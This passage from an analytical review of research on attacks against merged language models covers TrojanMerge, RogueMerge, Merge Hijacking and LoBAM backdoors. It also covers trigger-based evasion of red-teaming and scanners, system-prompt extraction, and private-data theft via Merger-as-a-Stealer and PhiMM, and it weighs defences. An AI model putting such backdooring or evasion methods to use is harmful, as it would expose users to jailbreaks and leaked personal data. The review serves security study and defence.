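| Second model, altered | 29.0 | 41.5 | 3.1 | 59.7 | 26.2 | 49.7 |
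| Merge of the originals | 1.9 | 50.8 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 24.0 | 61.2 |
| Merge of the altered models | 71.9 | 40.9 | 81.0 | 58.2 | 85.4 | 53.1 |

Merges of the original models gave harmful answers to 1.9% to 24.0% of the requests, while merges of the altered models did so for 71.9% to 85.4%. Li and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 1.9% to 85.4%, but the 1.9% is from Llama 2 and the 85.4% is from Mistral. Within each model family, the rise was 61 to 78 percentage points.

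The merging method made little difference. Besides the merge formula, Li and colleagues tried DARE, TIES and KnOTS, which re-expresses the updates in a shared set of directions before merging them. Averaged over the three families, the rates were 79.4% for the merge formula, 77.1% for DARE, 79.1% for TIES and 73.6% for KnOTS. Individual results ranged from 60.6% for Llama 2 with KnOTS to 88.1% for Llama 3 with TIES.

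Li and colleagues don't explain how they decided which answers were harmful. Incoherent answers misjudged as harmful probably didn't inflate the rates, because the altered merges still scored between 41% and 58% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, and their perplexity on ordinary text was only 8% to 17% higher than that of the clean merges. A different judge would probably change the figures by some points, but is unlikely to remove a gap of 60.

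### Do the altered models look safe on their own?

According to Li and colleagues, the altered models are about as safe as the originals until somebody merges them. The table supports this for three of the six models, which are both Mistral models and the second Llama 3 model. The other three were much less safe even before merging. Alteration raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 3.1% to 26.3%, or from about 16 to 137 out of 520. The rate rose from 8.1% to 29.0% for the second Llama 2 model and from 1.0% to 23.3% for the Llama 3 chat model.

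Whether such a model passes a safety test depends on what the tester compares it with. Mistral's unaltered chat model answers a quarter of these requests. A tester who accepts any model that answers fewer than 30% of them would accept all six altered models, including the altered Llama 2, which would look suspicious to anyone who knew how rarely the original answers.

The altered models also lost between 5.3 and 16.0 points on MMLU, a test of general ability. The two Mistral models, whose refusals looked almost unchanged, lost the most (16.0 and 14.4 points). So in every family, at least one of the two models would have shown a clear change on either the refusal test or MMLU. Perplexity would have been a weaker clue, since it rose by only 6% to 17%.

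These comparisons require an original model. The six models in the experiment have well-known public originals, but an attacker could present an altered file as a new medical or coding specialist. A tester might then mistake a lower general-knowledge score and a weaker tendency to refuse for side effects of specialising, since harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals too. The tester could still compare the file with the chat model it supposedly came from, but would have to decide how much decline is normal, which neither test shows.

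### What the attacker depends on

The victim has to merge both altered models. Li and colleagues merged altered models only in pairs, so they didn't test merging one altered model with a clean one, or adding a third model. Adding a clean third model to an equal average would cut each altered model's share from a half to a third, so only two thirds of the planned change would reach the merged model.

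One person can easily publish two models under different names, but getting a stranger to choose those two to merge is harder. An attacker who could do that might also be able to get the stranger to download a finished unsafe model, which would be much less work. Splitting the flaw between two models is worth the effort mainly when people test the models they download but not the merged model they make from them.

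The published rates also come from settings that favour the attack. Unless they state otherwise, Li and colleagues report results for whichever combination of merge settings they tried produced the most harmful answers. They then varied the settings one at a time, starting with the scaling factor, which multiplies the combined update before it is added to the base model. The attack had little effect at a factor of 0.4 or less, with a rate of 20.0% for Llama 3, as expected when at most 40% of the planned change is applied. The rate rose steeply at around 0.6 and was highest at 1.0.

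Merging the models in unequal shares weakened the attack, as the one-weight example would suggest. The Mistral merge answered 84.8% of the requests with a 60:40 split and 46.9% with a 90:10 split, which is still almost twice the rate of the clean merge.

For plain averaging, the objection about the choice of settings is weaker than it seems, because the attack works best when two models are combined in equal shares at full strength, which is the usual way to average. People who average two altered models without thinking about coefficients would get close to the worst result.

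Common settings for TIES and DARE may offer some protection. When TIES kept only the largest 10% of the changes, the altered Llama 3 merge answered 56.0% of the requests, and when it kept 50%, the merge answered 88.1%. Yadav and colleagues kept 20%. DARE had a larger effect on Llama 3, where dropping 80% of the changes reduced the rate to 14.2%. Yu and colleagues had found that DARE could often drop 90% without much loss of skill. But Mistral stayed above 63% at every drop rate, so DARE is not a reliable defence. Li and colleagues don't report how well the Llama 3 merge did on other tasks at the 80% setting, so it may have lost useful abilities along with the attack.

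### The defence that gave one model all the weight

Li and colleagues tried one defence, the safety-aware merging of Hammoud and colleagues, which chooses coefficients based on refusals as well as skills. When applied to the two altered models, it gave nearly all the weight to one of them. Li and colleagues call this a failure because the method didn't produce a merge that was both balanced and safe.

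The result looks better for the user. If one model has all the weight, the defence has in effect prevented the merge and left the user with that model alone. The user loses the other model's skills and keeps any damage the remaining model has, but avoids a model that answers 72% or more of harmful requests, whereas the altered models alone answered between 3.1% and 29.0%. Li and colleagues don't report a harmful response rate for the defended merges, so this benefit is unconfirmed. The weight would have to go almost entirely to one model, since a 90:10 split still left Mistral answering 46.9%.

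There is reason to expect this outcome from any defence that tests candidate merges for refusals, because TrojanMerge only works if each source model passes a safety test by itself. If a search finds that blends of the two models are unsafe, it can always give all the weight to one of them.

That argument requires the defence to test merged models, as the evolutionary search in the previous section does. But Hammoud and colleagues also propose a version that scores the source models separately and calculates their shares from those scores. Because this version never tests a merge, it can't detect a fault that exists only in the merged model. It would also tend to give similar shares to two similarly good models, and TrojanMerge is most effective when the shares are equal. Li and colleagues don't name the version they used, but they describe an optimisation that converged on lopsided shares,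 which fits the version that scores candidate merges.

### Testing the finished merge

A short test of the merged model would expose TrojanMerge, even if the user didn't know which source model was altered or how. The altered Llama 2 merge had the lowest rate of the three in the table, yet it would answer about fourteen out of twenty AdvBench requests. A clean Llama 2 merge would probably answer none or one.

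A platform that hosts models for download can't do this so easily, because it doesn't know which models people will combine. *When Skills Meet Safety*, by Ma and colleagues, reports that public hubs already hold tens of thousands of merged models. Ten thousand compatible models can form almost 50 million pairs, and each pair can be merged with many different coefficients. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes the same problem for adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users load on top of a model. Its experiments produced adapters that seem harmless individually but suppress refusals when combined, again without a trigger. The paper concludes that checking every combination would take an infeasible amount of computing. A user needs to check only the combination they have chosen.

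Even then, no test can include every possible input, as Song and Zheng point out. TrojanMerge is easy to catch after merging because the merged model answers ordinary harmful requests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, altered just one source model, which answered none of their harmful requests before merging. The merged model still refused most of these requests, but it answered 86% to 96% of them when they contained a trigger that only the attacker would know.

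## One malicious model contributed to a merge

TrojanMerge works only if the victim picks both of the attacker's models. An attack that needed only one malicious model would be much easier. The attacker could, for example, publish a model that is good at following instructions and wait for somebody to merge it with several benign ones. But the attacker would control only one task vector and have to guess everything else about the merge.

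### How merging dilutes a planted behaviour

Many attacks that work in a single model stop working after it is merged with others. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) showed this for four existing backdoor attacks on image classifiers, in which a small patch on an image makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen label. The attacks succeeded 89% to 100% of the time in the contributed classifier. After it was merged with five clean classifiers, none succeeded more than 29% of the time, and most stayed below 10%.

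The main cause is the merging coefficient. People who merge models for different tasks often use a coefficient of 0.3, so the merged model receives only 30% of the planted change. The planted behaviour can shrink by much more than the change does. Suppose the model outputs the attacker's label whenever that label's score passes 1, and the full planted change adds 1.5 to the score when the patch is present. At a coefficient of 0.3, the change adds only 0.45, so the attack goes from always working to never working.

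Task vectors from the benign models also interfere with the planted change, though they seldom cancel it directly. In the BadMerging experiments, task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.042. Updates this close to perpendicular can still damage each other. When Choudhary and colleagues merged two such updates, one erased the skill the other had added.

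Interference can also help the attacker. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as a separate weight update, equal to the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one with the same fine-tuning, and distinguishes task vectors that weaken the backdoor from those that strengthen it. Chen and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues, who merged backdoored models with others to dilute the backdoors. This may work when the attacker didn't plan for merging, but the attacks described below were designed with merging in mind.

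### Attacks on merged image classifiers

BadMerging presents a backdoor designed to work at small coefficients as well as large ones. On the attacker's own task, the merged classifier gave the chosen label to 97% to 100% of images with the patch, under five merging methods. The attack also worked on tasks that other people had contributed, succeeding 89% to nearly 100% of the time. For example, an attacker who supplied a classifier for everyday objects could make the merged model read a speed limit sign as a stop sign, even though the traffic sign classifier in the merge was clean. Ordinary accuracy was 76.4% for a backdoored merge and 76.5% for a clean one, too close to reveal the backdoor.

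These attackers had fine-tuned every weight in the classifier's image-processing part, which takes more computing power as models grow. Many people instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added numbers and keeps the original weights fixed during training. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *LoBAM* that BadMerging was much less effective under LoRA. Its success rate fell from 98.6% to between 47% and 59% on the attacker's own task, and from 98.3% to between 30% and 42% on other contributors' tasks. The weights in the LoRA versions had moved less than a tenth as far, so the planted change was smaller before merging diluted it.

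LoBAM restores the effect by amplifying the malicious part of the update. On one image task it succeeded more than 98% of the time, compared with at most 57% for the next best attack. This made the attack practical for attackers with limited resources, but a larger change is also more likely to damage the model's normal performance, and that damage became a problem when other researchers tried LoBAM on language models.

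### From image labels to generated text

A classifier picks one label, whereas a language model writes an answer fragment by fragment, and each fragment depends on the ones before it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *RogueMerge*, a paper with the same lead author as BadMerging, that small errors introduced by a merge therefore compound. If a model has a chance p of producing each fragment as the attacker planned, and the chances are independent, then

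chance of an exact n-fragment output = pⁿ

When p is 99%, a 200-fragment output is exactly right only 13% of the time. These errors matter most for attacks that require exact wording. A harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so changing a few words may not make it harmless.

Compounding can't be the whole explanation. At the same p, a four-fragment web address would still come out right 96% of the time, yet merging has cut the success rate of some planted backdoors with outputs about that short from 100% to 0%. In those cases the merge must have damaged the behaviour itself, as in the example where the score no longer passes 1.

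Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, presented what they call the first backdoor attack on merges of language models. They contributed one malicious model to merges based on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. The backdoor made the merged model answer with a fixed word whenever a rare trigger word appeared. The main tests used three classification tasks, including spotting hate speech in tweets, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time under four merging methods. In the same merges on Llama, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0.

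Yuan and colleagues also tested the LoBAM attack. With moderate amplification, the attack's success rate fell to almost zero after merging. Stronger amplification raised it to 100% but lowered the merged model's accuracy at detecting hate speech to 60.8%, compared with 85.8% for a clean merge and 84.8% with Merge Hijacking.

A fixed word is about the easiest output to preserve in a merge. Later tests of Merge Hijacking produced widely varying results. When Zhang and colleagues used it to plant a web address in merges of four more demanding skills, it succeeded 0% of the time under all four methods in their main comparison. Chen and colleagues adapted it to produce harmful answers when a trigger appeared. This version succeeded 73% to 93% of the time in merges of two models. In merges of three, it succeeded about 92% of the time under TIES but 7% or less under the simple merge formula and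 DARE.

So the same basic technique has scored from 0 to 100%, depending on the task and the merge. Neither later test is a strict replication, because both teams adapted the attack to goals it wasn't built for. Each team was also comparing it with a new attack of its own.

In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, the contributed models gave harmful answers to about 60% of requests before merging, even without the trigger. Merging them with one clean model lowered that rate to below 9%, but the rate with the trigger stayed high. A victim who saw the model refusing requests again might have concluded that the merge had repaired it.

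### RogueMerge

Zhang and colleagues built RogueMerge in 2026 to plant any of four faults through a single contributed model. The first is a backdoor that makes the merged model output a chosen web address. The second makes it more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text override the user's request. The third makes it answer harmful requests, and the fourth makes it reveal its system prompt, the confidential instructions a company gives a model before users reach it. The researchers optimised the malicious update to survive merge settings that the attacker doesn't know. Theft of training data is a separate attack, which the next section covers.

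Most of the experiments merged four fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, each specialised in one task: maths, medicine, following instructions, or answering questions in several languages. The instruction-following model was the malicious one. For the jailbreak tests, the researchers added a fifth model trained for safety, so that the attack had to overcome an extra source of refusals. They evaluated more than 170 merged models and six merging algorithms.

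The table averages the results over four of those algorithms. In-domain prompts are new prompts of the kind the attacker trained on, and out-of-domain prompts come from other sources. The middle column shows the best result of any earlier method, including ordinary fine-tuning.

| Fault | Clean merge: in-domain / out-of-domain (%) | Best earlier attack: in-domain / out-of-domain (%) | RogueMerge: in-domain / out-of-domain (%) |
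|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0 / 0 | 22.5 / 51.9 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Prompt injection | 29.5 / 34.6 | 43.3 / 44.4 | 48.3 / 47.3 |
| Jailbreaking | 2.0 / 27.0 | 18.5 / 53.5 | 77.3 / 68.3 |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8 / 8.0 | 39.8 / 39.4 | 78.0 / 78.9 |

The in-domain jailbreak tests used plain harmful requests. Clean merges answered 2% of them, while RogueMerge's merges answered 77.3%, even though they included the safety-trained model. The out-of-domain tests included jailbreaks that users had written to get around refusals, which is why clean merges already answered 27%. RogueMerge beat the best earlier attack by only 15 points on these tests. The tests used 100 in-domain and 300 out-of-domain jailbreak prompts, so sampling error alone could shift each rate by five to ten points. That error is too small to undermine the main result, but it makes small differences between merging methods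 hard to interpret.

RogueMerge is weakest at prompt injection. Injections already succeeded against clean merges about a third of the time, and RogueMerge raised that rate by 13 to 19 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the modest rise to the model's limited ability, because an injection counts as a success only if the model carries out the injected instruction correctly. Qwen2.5 7B, a more capable model, reached about 57%, though its clean merges were also more vulnerable to begin with.

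The table understates RogueMerge's advantage in one respect. A victim has to want the contributed model, and LoBAM's amplification made that model much worse at following instructions. On a test of this ability, the honest version scored 226% of the base model's result, and RogueMerge's versions scored 221% to 234%. The version with LoBAM's jailbreak fault scored only 71%, so anyone who tried it would probably have rejected it.

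The compromised merges also did slightly better than clean ones on the intended skills. With the simple merge formula, they averaged 128% to 133% of the base model's scores, compared with 123% for a clean merge. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training the contributed model to keep its skills after merging. A person who chose source models by benchmark scores would have favoured the malicious one.

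### What weakens the attack

RogueMerge is less effective when more models are merged. Its jailbreak success fell from 88% to 63.8% as the number of merged tasks rose to five. Its success also depends on the merging method. On in-domain prompts, jailbreak success was 92% under TIES but 54% under DELLA, which randomly drops changes and is more likely to drop small ones. Zhang and colleagues think DELLA discards parts of the update that the attack needs.

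Small coefficients also weaken the attack. Zhang and colleagues varied the malicious model's coefficient only between 0.25 and 0.4, and success declined towards the lower end. They argue that people rarely use a value like 0.1 because the model would contribute too little of its skill. That is reasonable for the simple merge formula, but in a plain average each of five models gets a share of 0.2, and each of ten gets 0.1. The experiments don't show how well RogueMerge works at those shares.

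Adding more models to a merge may not weaken a backdoor if their coefficients aren't reduced. Chen and colleagues gave every model a coefficient of 1 and increased the number of models from two to seven. Their backdoor, which activates only after merging, worked 93% to 96% of the time throughout. By seven models, the merge also answered 92.5% of harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger, although each source model had answered fewer than 5% of them. Every merge included the malicious model, so we can't tell from this experiment whether seven clean models would also have lost their refusals.

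RogueMerge also requires all the models to share an architecture and a base, as standard merging methods do, but the bases don't have to match exactly. In one test, the benign models came from a version of Llama 3 further trained on astronomy, while the malicious model came from the original. Jailbreak success was 71.5%, about the same as when the bases matched, but backdoor success fell from 99.3% to 84.3%.

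No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments yet. The programme committee of the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper and called the evaluation extensive. Its one noteworthy concern was that the merged models share a base and architecture, and it said that merging across different architectures remains an open question. The attack had a jailbreak success rate of about 80% on both Qwen3 and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, which suggests that it isn't specific to Llama, but these results come from the same researchers.

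### Screening and repairing the contributed model

Zhang and colleagues found that a malicious model's task vector didn't stand out when compared with the others in a merge. They measured how far each vector's direction differed from the rest, as one minus cosine similarity. In the jailbreak merge, the malicious vector's average distance was 0.963, and the honest ones ranged from 0.963 to 0.980. Clustering the vectors didn't separate the malicious one either. Honest models trained for different tasks already differ so much that an unusual vector isn't suspicious.

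Another approach, norm clipping, shrinks any update above a set size without trying to identify the malicious model. The table shows its effect on RogueMerge. Skill scores are averages over the merged tasks, as a percentage of the base model's results. A clean merge without clipping scored 123.

| Cap on update size | Backdoor success (%) | Skill score of that merge | Jailbreak success (%) | Skill score of that merge |
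|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 132 | 69.8 | 128 |
| 1.5 | 80.0 | 130 | 46.5 | 117 |
| 1.0 | 40.5 | 123 | 40.3 | 115 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 112 | 29.5 | 114 |

Zhang and colleagues call the trade-off prohibitive, but that seems too strong for the backdoor. The middle cap more than halved the backdoor's success rate and left the merge as skilled as a clean one. The strictest cap removed the backdoor and kept about half of a clean merge's improvement over the base model, which some victims would accept. Clipping did less against the jailbreak fault, which still succeeded 29.5% of the time under the strictest cap, while a clean merge answered about 14.5% of the same prompts. System prompt extraction fell only from 78% to 66%.

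More targeted defences exist, mostly for image classifiers. *Backdoor Vectors* proposes subtracting a known kind of backdoor update, even when the victim doesn't know what the attacker planted. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) assumes the defender has several models and doesn't know which, if any, contains a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tests defences against both BadMerging and LoBAM. It is uncertain how well these defences carry over to generated text, since BadMerging itself succeeded 0% of the time, even before merging, when Yuan and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.

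Further training has worked poorly as a repair. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the contributed model before merging it, which assumes that victims already suspect that model or are willing to do this to every model they download. Fine-tuning on clean instructions reduced jailbreak success from 69.8% to 58.3% and barely affected the other faults. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another, lowered backdoor success from 99.3% to 59.8% but had little effect on the rest.

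Pruning, which removes selected weights, had only a slight effect on jailbreaks, which still succeeded 63% of the time. But it cut system prompt extraction from 78% to 37.3% with almost no loss of skill, a larger effect than the paper's summary suggests. The defender in that test had samples of the attack to guide the pruning, which a real victim might lack.

Yuan and colleagues tested ways to repair a model after merging. They fine-tuned a merge containing the Merge Hijacking backdoor on clean examples and then pruned it, but the backdoor still worked every time. Rewording users' inputs before they reached the model removed some of the triggers and lowered the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. A filter that replaced suspicious output completely stopped the backdoor from producing a fixed word, but accuracy at detecting hate speech fell from 84.8% to 56.8%. When the backdoor produced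 a wrong label instead, it got past the filter about 70% of the time.

### Red-teaming the merged model

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults before someone else does. Zhang and colleagues concede that it exposes the basic form of their prompt injection, jailbreak and extraction attacks. Those faults are always active, so a tester who sends harmful requests would see the same success rate as an attacker. As with TrojanMerge, a short test of the merged model would be enough to find them.

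An attacker can hide the fault from red-teaming by making it depend on a trigger. In another experiment, the contributed model misbehaved only when the input contained a chosen word. Without that word, the jailbreak success rates of the contributed and merged models stayed within 3.5 points of their clean counterparts, so red-teaming found nothing unusual. When the word was present, jailbreak success was only 4 points lower than in the basic attack.

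Testers can easily think of harmful requests, but a trigger is hard to find because it can be any word or phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testers who try one learn nothing about the rest. Scanners therefore look for indirect signs, such as an output that the model is unusually likely to produce. One scanner, BAIT, gave RogueMerge's backdoor a suspicion score of 0.38, well below its alarm threshold of 0.85. Another tool, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, didn't include it in its top 20 guesses.

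Red-teaming still helps when it forces an attacker to use a trigger, because only people who know the trigger can then exploit the fault. This greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse the merged model. An always-active jailbreak fault would give harmful answers to everybody, including people who have never heard of the attack. The remaining risk is that the contributor, or someone who has learned the trigger from them, finds a deployed copy.

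The trigger also has to appear in the input to work, and Li and colleagues point out that defences often exploit this. Chen and colleagues tested two detectors that examine a model's behaviour on individual requests. The first, BEAT, scored 50% to 57% at separating triggered from ordinary harmful requests on the contributed models, where the trigger has no effect yet, and 94% to 100% on the merged models. Guessing would score 50%. The second, ConfGuard, found nothing before merging and caught most triggered requests afterwards.

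These detectors can't certify a model in advance because they need a triggered request. They could help a company that runs a merged model for customers and can monitor incoming requests. Zhang and colleagues did not test such defences, so nobody has shown whether they would detect RogueMerge.

Ordinary safety scores can even rise when a malicious model is added to a merge. Chen and colleagues presented their altered Llama model as a safety specialist, and it behaved like one without the trigger. Adding it to a merge of coding and language models raised the merge's HarmBench safety score from 73.8% to 83.3%, but the trigger still made merges containing that model answer most harmful requests.

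## Private data extracted through a merged model

RogueMerge and TrojanMerge change what a merged model will do. A merge can also expose what one of its source models learned. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chat model on its correspondence, trains it to refuse questions about individual patients, and merges it with a maths model from a public hub. If the merge weakens the refusals but leaves the patients' details in the weights, people who can chat with the merged model may be able to get those details out. (The system prompt extraction that Zhang and colleagues tested is a different problem, because a system prompt reaches the model while it is running and isn't part of its training data.)

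### How a model keeps what it won't reveal

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to each next fragment of its training text. Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar or common facts, but some text follows no general rule. Nothing about a person's name predicts the last four digits of their phone number, so a model that reliably produces the right digits must have memorised them. Earlier research summarised in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that memorisation grows with model size and with the number of copies of a text in the training data.

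*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes two privacy attacks on language models. Extraction recovers information from the training data. Membership inference determines whether a particular text was in that data, which can do harm even if the attacker already has the text. For example, an attacker who learns that someone's letter was in a cancer clinic's training data also learns that the person was a patient there.

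Safety training can stop a model from giving a memorised fact without removing the fact. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the models refused all 159 test questions about geography, such as what the capital of Canada is. When the same questions came with a list of possible answers that included the right one, the models chose correctly 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original Qwen3 8B.

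Liu and colleagues found the same with copyrighted books, and concluded that alignment "hides memorization rather than removing it." The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced passages from the books, while the instruction-tuned version reproduced almost none. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned version on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back most of the memorised text, including passages from two French novels, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

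### Ordinary merging makes memories fade

Merging can weaken a model's memorisation of training data as well as its refusals. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each. Of these, 1,000 were the same for all three copies and 2,000 were different for each. They measured memorisation with a ratio that is 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorises more.

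Each fine-tuned model scored 0.22 on its own articles, where a lower score means more memorisation. The merged model, an average of the three, scored about 0.66 on articles that only one of them had seen and 0.24 on articles they had all seen. By this measure, merging undid more than half of what a single model had memorised but kept nearly everything that all three had memorised. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports a similar contrast between shared and unshared knowledge in image models.

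The likely cause is the same dilution that weakens planted backdoors. Zaman and colleagues therefore propose merging as a way to protect privacy. But the protection depends on how much weight each model gets in the merge. A company that merges a small amount of someone else's model into its own may keep 80% of its own update, along with most of what that update memorised. Even an equal average doesn't dilute an update that all three models share, so a personal record that appears in several models' training data gets little protection.

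### Merger-as-a-Stealer

To extract private data, an attacker needs a merged model that retains the memorised data but no longer refuses to reveal it. In *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) considered a setting in which several organisations each send a model to a trusted coordinator. The coordinator merges the models and lets all the participants query the result, but doesn't give them its weights.

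One participant is malicious. This attacker knows the shared base model and the names of some people whose details it wants, but has neither the victim's model nor the victim's data. It contributes a model that tends to answer questions about personal details but doesn't contain the details themselves, which have to come from the victim's model. The attacker then asks the merged model for them.

Lu and colleagues attacked five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first made each model memorise the email addresses of 200 people, then trained it to refuse to reveal them. For the refusal training, they used DPO and KTO, two methods that steer a model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones. Some addresses came from the emails of Enron, a US energy company whose correspondence became public after its collapse. Others came from LeakPII, a synthetic dataset the researchers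 created.

Before merging, no victim model leaked more than 3.5% of the addresses, and most leaked none. The table shows the percentage of addresses that the attacker recovered exactly after a SLERP merge in which the malicious model had a share of 0.2.

| Victim model | Enron, DPO | Enron, KTO | LeakPII, DPO | LeakPII, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 76.0 | 70.0 | 17.5 | 27.0 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 76.0 | 65.0 | 35.0 | 67.0 |
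| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 76.0 | 41.5 | 59.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.0 | 54.0 | 12.5 | 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 68.0 |

The simple merge formula gave similar results for LLaMA-2 with DPO, at 75.5% on Enron and 20.5% on LeakPII.

All five victim models in the first column have the same score, 152 addresses out of 200 (76%). Models this different are unlikely to match by coincidence, so the test probably had a ceiling, for example because the scoring couldn't recognise the other 48 addresses. If so, the attack recovered nearly everything the test could count, and the scores can't be used to judge which model or merging method is safer.

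The LeakPII scores, though lower, are better evidence of memorisation. Many real addresses can be guessed from a name and an employer, but LeakPII's addresses contain four to six random digits. Even someone who knew the rest of an address would have at best a one in 10,000 chance of guessing the digits. Lu and colleagues think the digits explain why recovery was lower.

The attacker doesn't have to choose targets before the merge. In another test on LLaMA-2, Lu and colleagues prepared the malicious model with the names of people who weren't in the victim's data. The recovery rate fell from 73.5% to 70.5% for home addresses and from 61.5% to 52.5% for phone numbers, but rose from 17% to 36% for email addresses.

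### Why an intermediate share works best

Using Qwen1.5 14B, Lu and colleagues merged an attacker's model with a victim's model in varying proportions and tried to extract five kinds of synthetic data.

| Attacker's share | Home address (%) | Email (%) | Social security number (%) | Phone (%) | Bitcoin address (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 17.0 | 33.5 |
| 0.25 | 65.0 | 53.5 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
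| 0.30 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 2.0 |

The victim's update contains both the memories and the refusals, so a larger attacker's share weakens both. The attacker needs a share at which the refusals have mostly failed and the memories still work. Recovery is the product of two rates:

recovery = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are correct

As an invented example, suppose the merged model answers 60%, 85% and 95% of the questions at the three shares, and that 80%, 76% and 58% of those answers are correct. Recovery would be 48%, 65% and 55%, close to the results for home addresses. A middle share can therefore give the highest recovery even when the answer rate only rises and accuracy only falls as the share grows. According to Lu and colleagues, the merged model still refuses when the attacker's share is below 0.05, and makes up details when it is above 0.4.

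The best share depends on what the attacker wants to extract. Recovery of Bitcoin addresses was highest at the smallest share and almost disappeared at 0.30. These addresses are long random strings, so small errors compound, as they do in attacks that require exact wording. If errors are independent, lowering per-character accuracy from 97% to 89% cuts the chance of getting all 34 characters right from about 36% to 2%.

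A test with three models supports this explanation. The third was the unmodified base model, so the victim's and attacker's shares could vary separately. Recovery of Bitcoin addresses depended mainly on the victim's share. When the victim's share was 0.8, the attacker recovered 33.5% of the addresses with a share of 0.20 and 25% with a share of 0.10. When the victim's share was 0.7, the attacker recovered 2% or less with a share of either 0.30 or 0.15. The refusals mattered more for email addresses, which are easier to memorize. With the victim's share at 0.8, halving the attacker's share from 0.20 to 0.10 cut recovery of email addresses from 35% to 12.5%.

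With only 200 people in each test, the drop in home addresses from 65% to 55% is barely larger than chance could produce, but the collapse for Bitcoin addresses is far too large to be chance.

### PhiMM

*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies a victim who downloads the malicious model voluntarily. The victim has fine-tuned a model on private data and wants to add a skill such as maths, so they merge it with a specialist model from a public hub and put the result on a website where anyone can chat with it. In the attack, called PhiMM, the specialist model is a disguised "phishing model".

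The phishing model adds a hidden ability to the merged model. When the attacker enters a particular instruction and a text with its personal details blanked out, the merged model tries to fill in the blanks from the victim's training data. Another version of the phishing model predicts whether a text was in that data. The attacker sees only the merged model's written answers.

Averaged over three private datasets, the victim's Llama 3.2 3B model scored 4.1% on maths questions before merging, 50.3% after merging with a genuine maths model, and 44.8% after merging with the phishing model disguised as one. A victim who checked only the maths scores would probably have been satisfied with either merge.

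The attacker's instruction recovered 2.8% of the personal details before merging, 2.7% after a merge with honest specialist models and 15.4% after a merge with disguised phishing models. Merging alone therefore didn't cause the leak. Lu and colleagues compared the malicious merge with the unmerged victim model rather than with an honest merge, so some of the rise they measured could come from the loss of refusals that an ordinary merge can cause.

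### The choice of baseline

How much PhiMM adds to the danger depends on what an attacker could do without it. The table shows three ways of extracting details from Llama 3.2 3B after training on Enron emails. The merge weighted the models equally.

| Extraction method | Before the merge (%) | After the merge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix attack: the model continues the text that comes before the detail | 17.4 | 10.9 |
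| Ordinary request to fill in the blank | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| The attacker's instruction | 3.3 | 27.4 |

After the merge, recovery with the attacker's instruction rose eightfold. But an attacker could already have recovered 17.4% from the unmerged model with the prefix attack, so the merge improved on the best available attack by only 10 percentage points. Merging weakened the prefix attack because, according to Guo and colleagues, it changed the weights that predict the next fragment of text.

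Merging also made private data easier to extract in the other experiments. Guo and colleagues tested four small models on each of three private datasets. Across these twelve combinations, the attacker's instruction recovered an average of 2.3% of the details before merging and 15.0% afterwards, a rise of 12.7 percentage points. The average rise was only 4.9 points when compared with whichever attack worked best before merging.

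Guo and colleagues report average increases of 3.9% for PII and 17.4% for membership inference. The membership inference figure roughly agrees with their detailed results, but the PII figure is lower than either average above, and they don't explain how they calculated it.

Scoring also affected the baseline. An answer to the attacker's instruction counted only if the detail came after a set label, which the unmerged model had never learned to use, so some of its apparent resistance may have been a failure to follow the format. Format failures were an even bigger problem in membership inference. In one test, the unmerged Qwen model gave neither of the two permitted answers for 3,951 of about 4,000 texts.

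A more basic problem is determining whether a model memorized a detail or guessed it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) argues that many tests overstate leakage because the prompt contains clues to the answer. When its experiments controlled for these clues, leakage became rare. In PhiMM, the easiest details to recover were locations in two of the datasets and gender in the third. Both have few likely values, which makes them easier to guess.

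The attacker in PhiMM trained on half of each dataset, and the victim trained on the other half. Enron employees often wrote about the same offices and colleagues, so the phishing model could have learned which details usually fill a blank in their emails. Testing the phishing model on the victim's half before merging would show how much it could guess.

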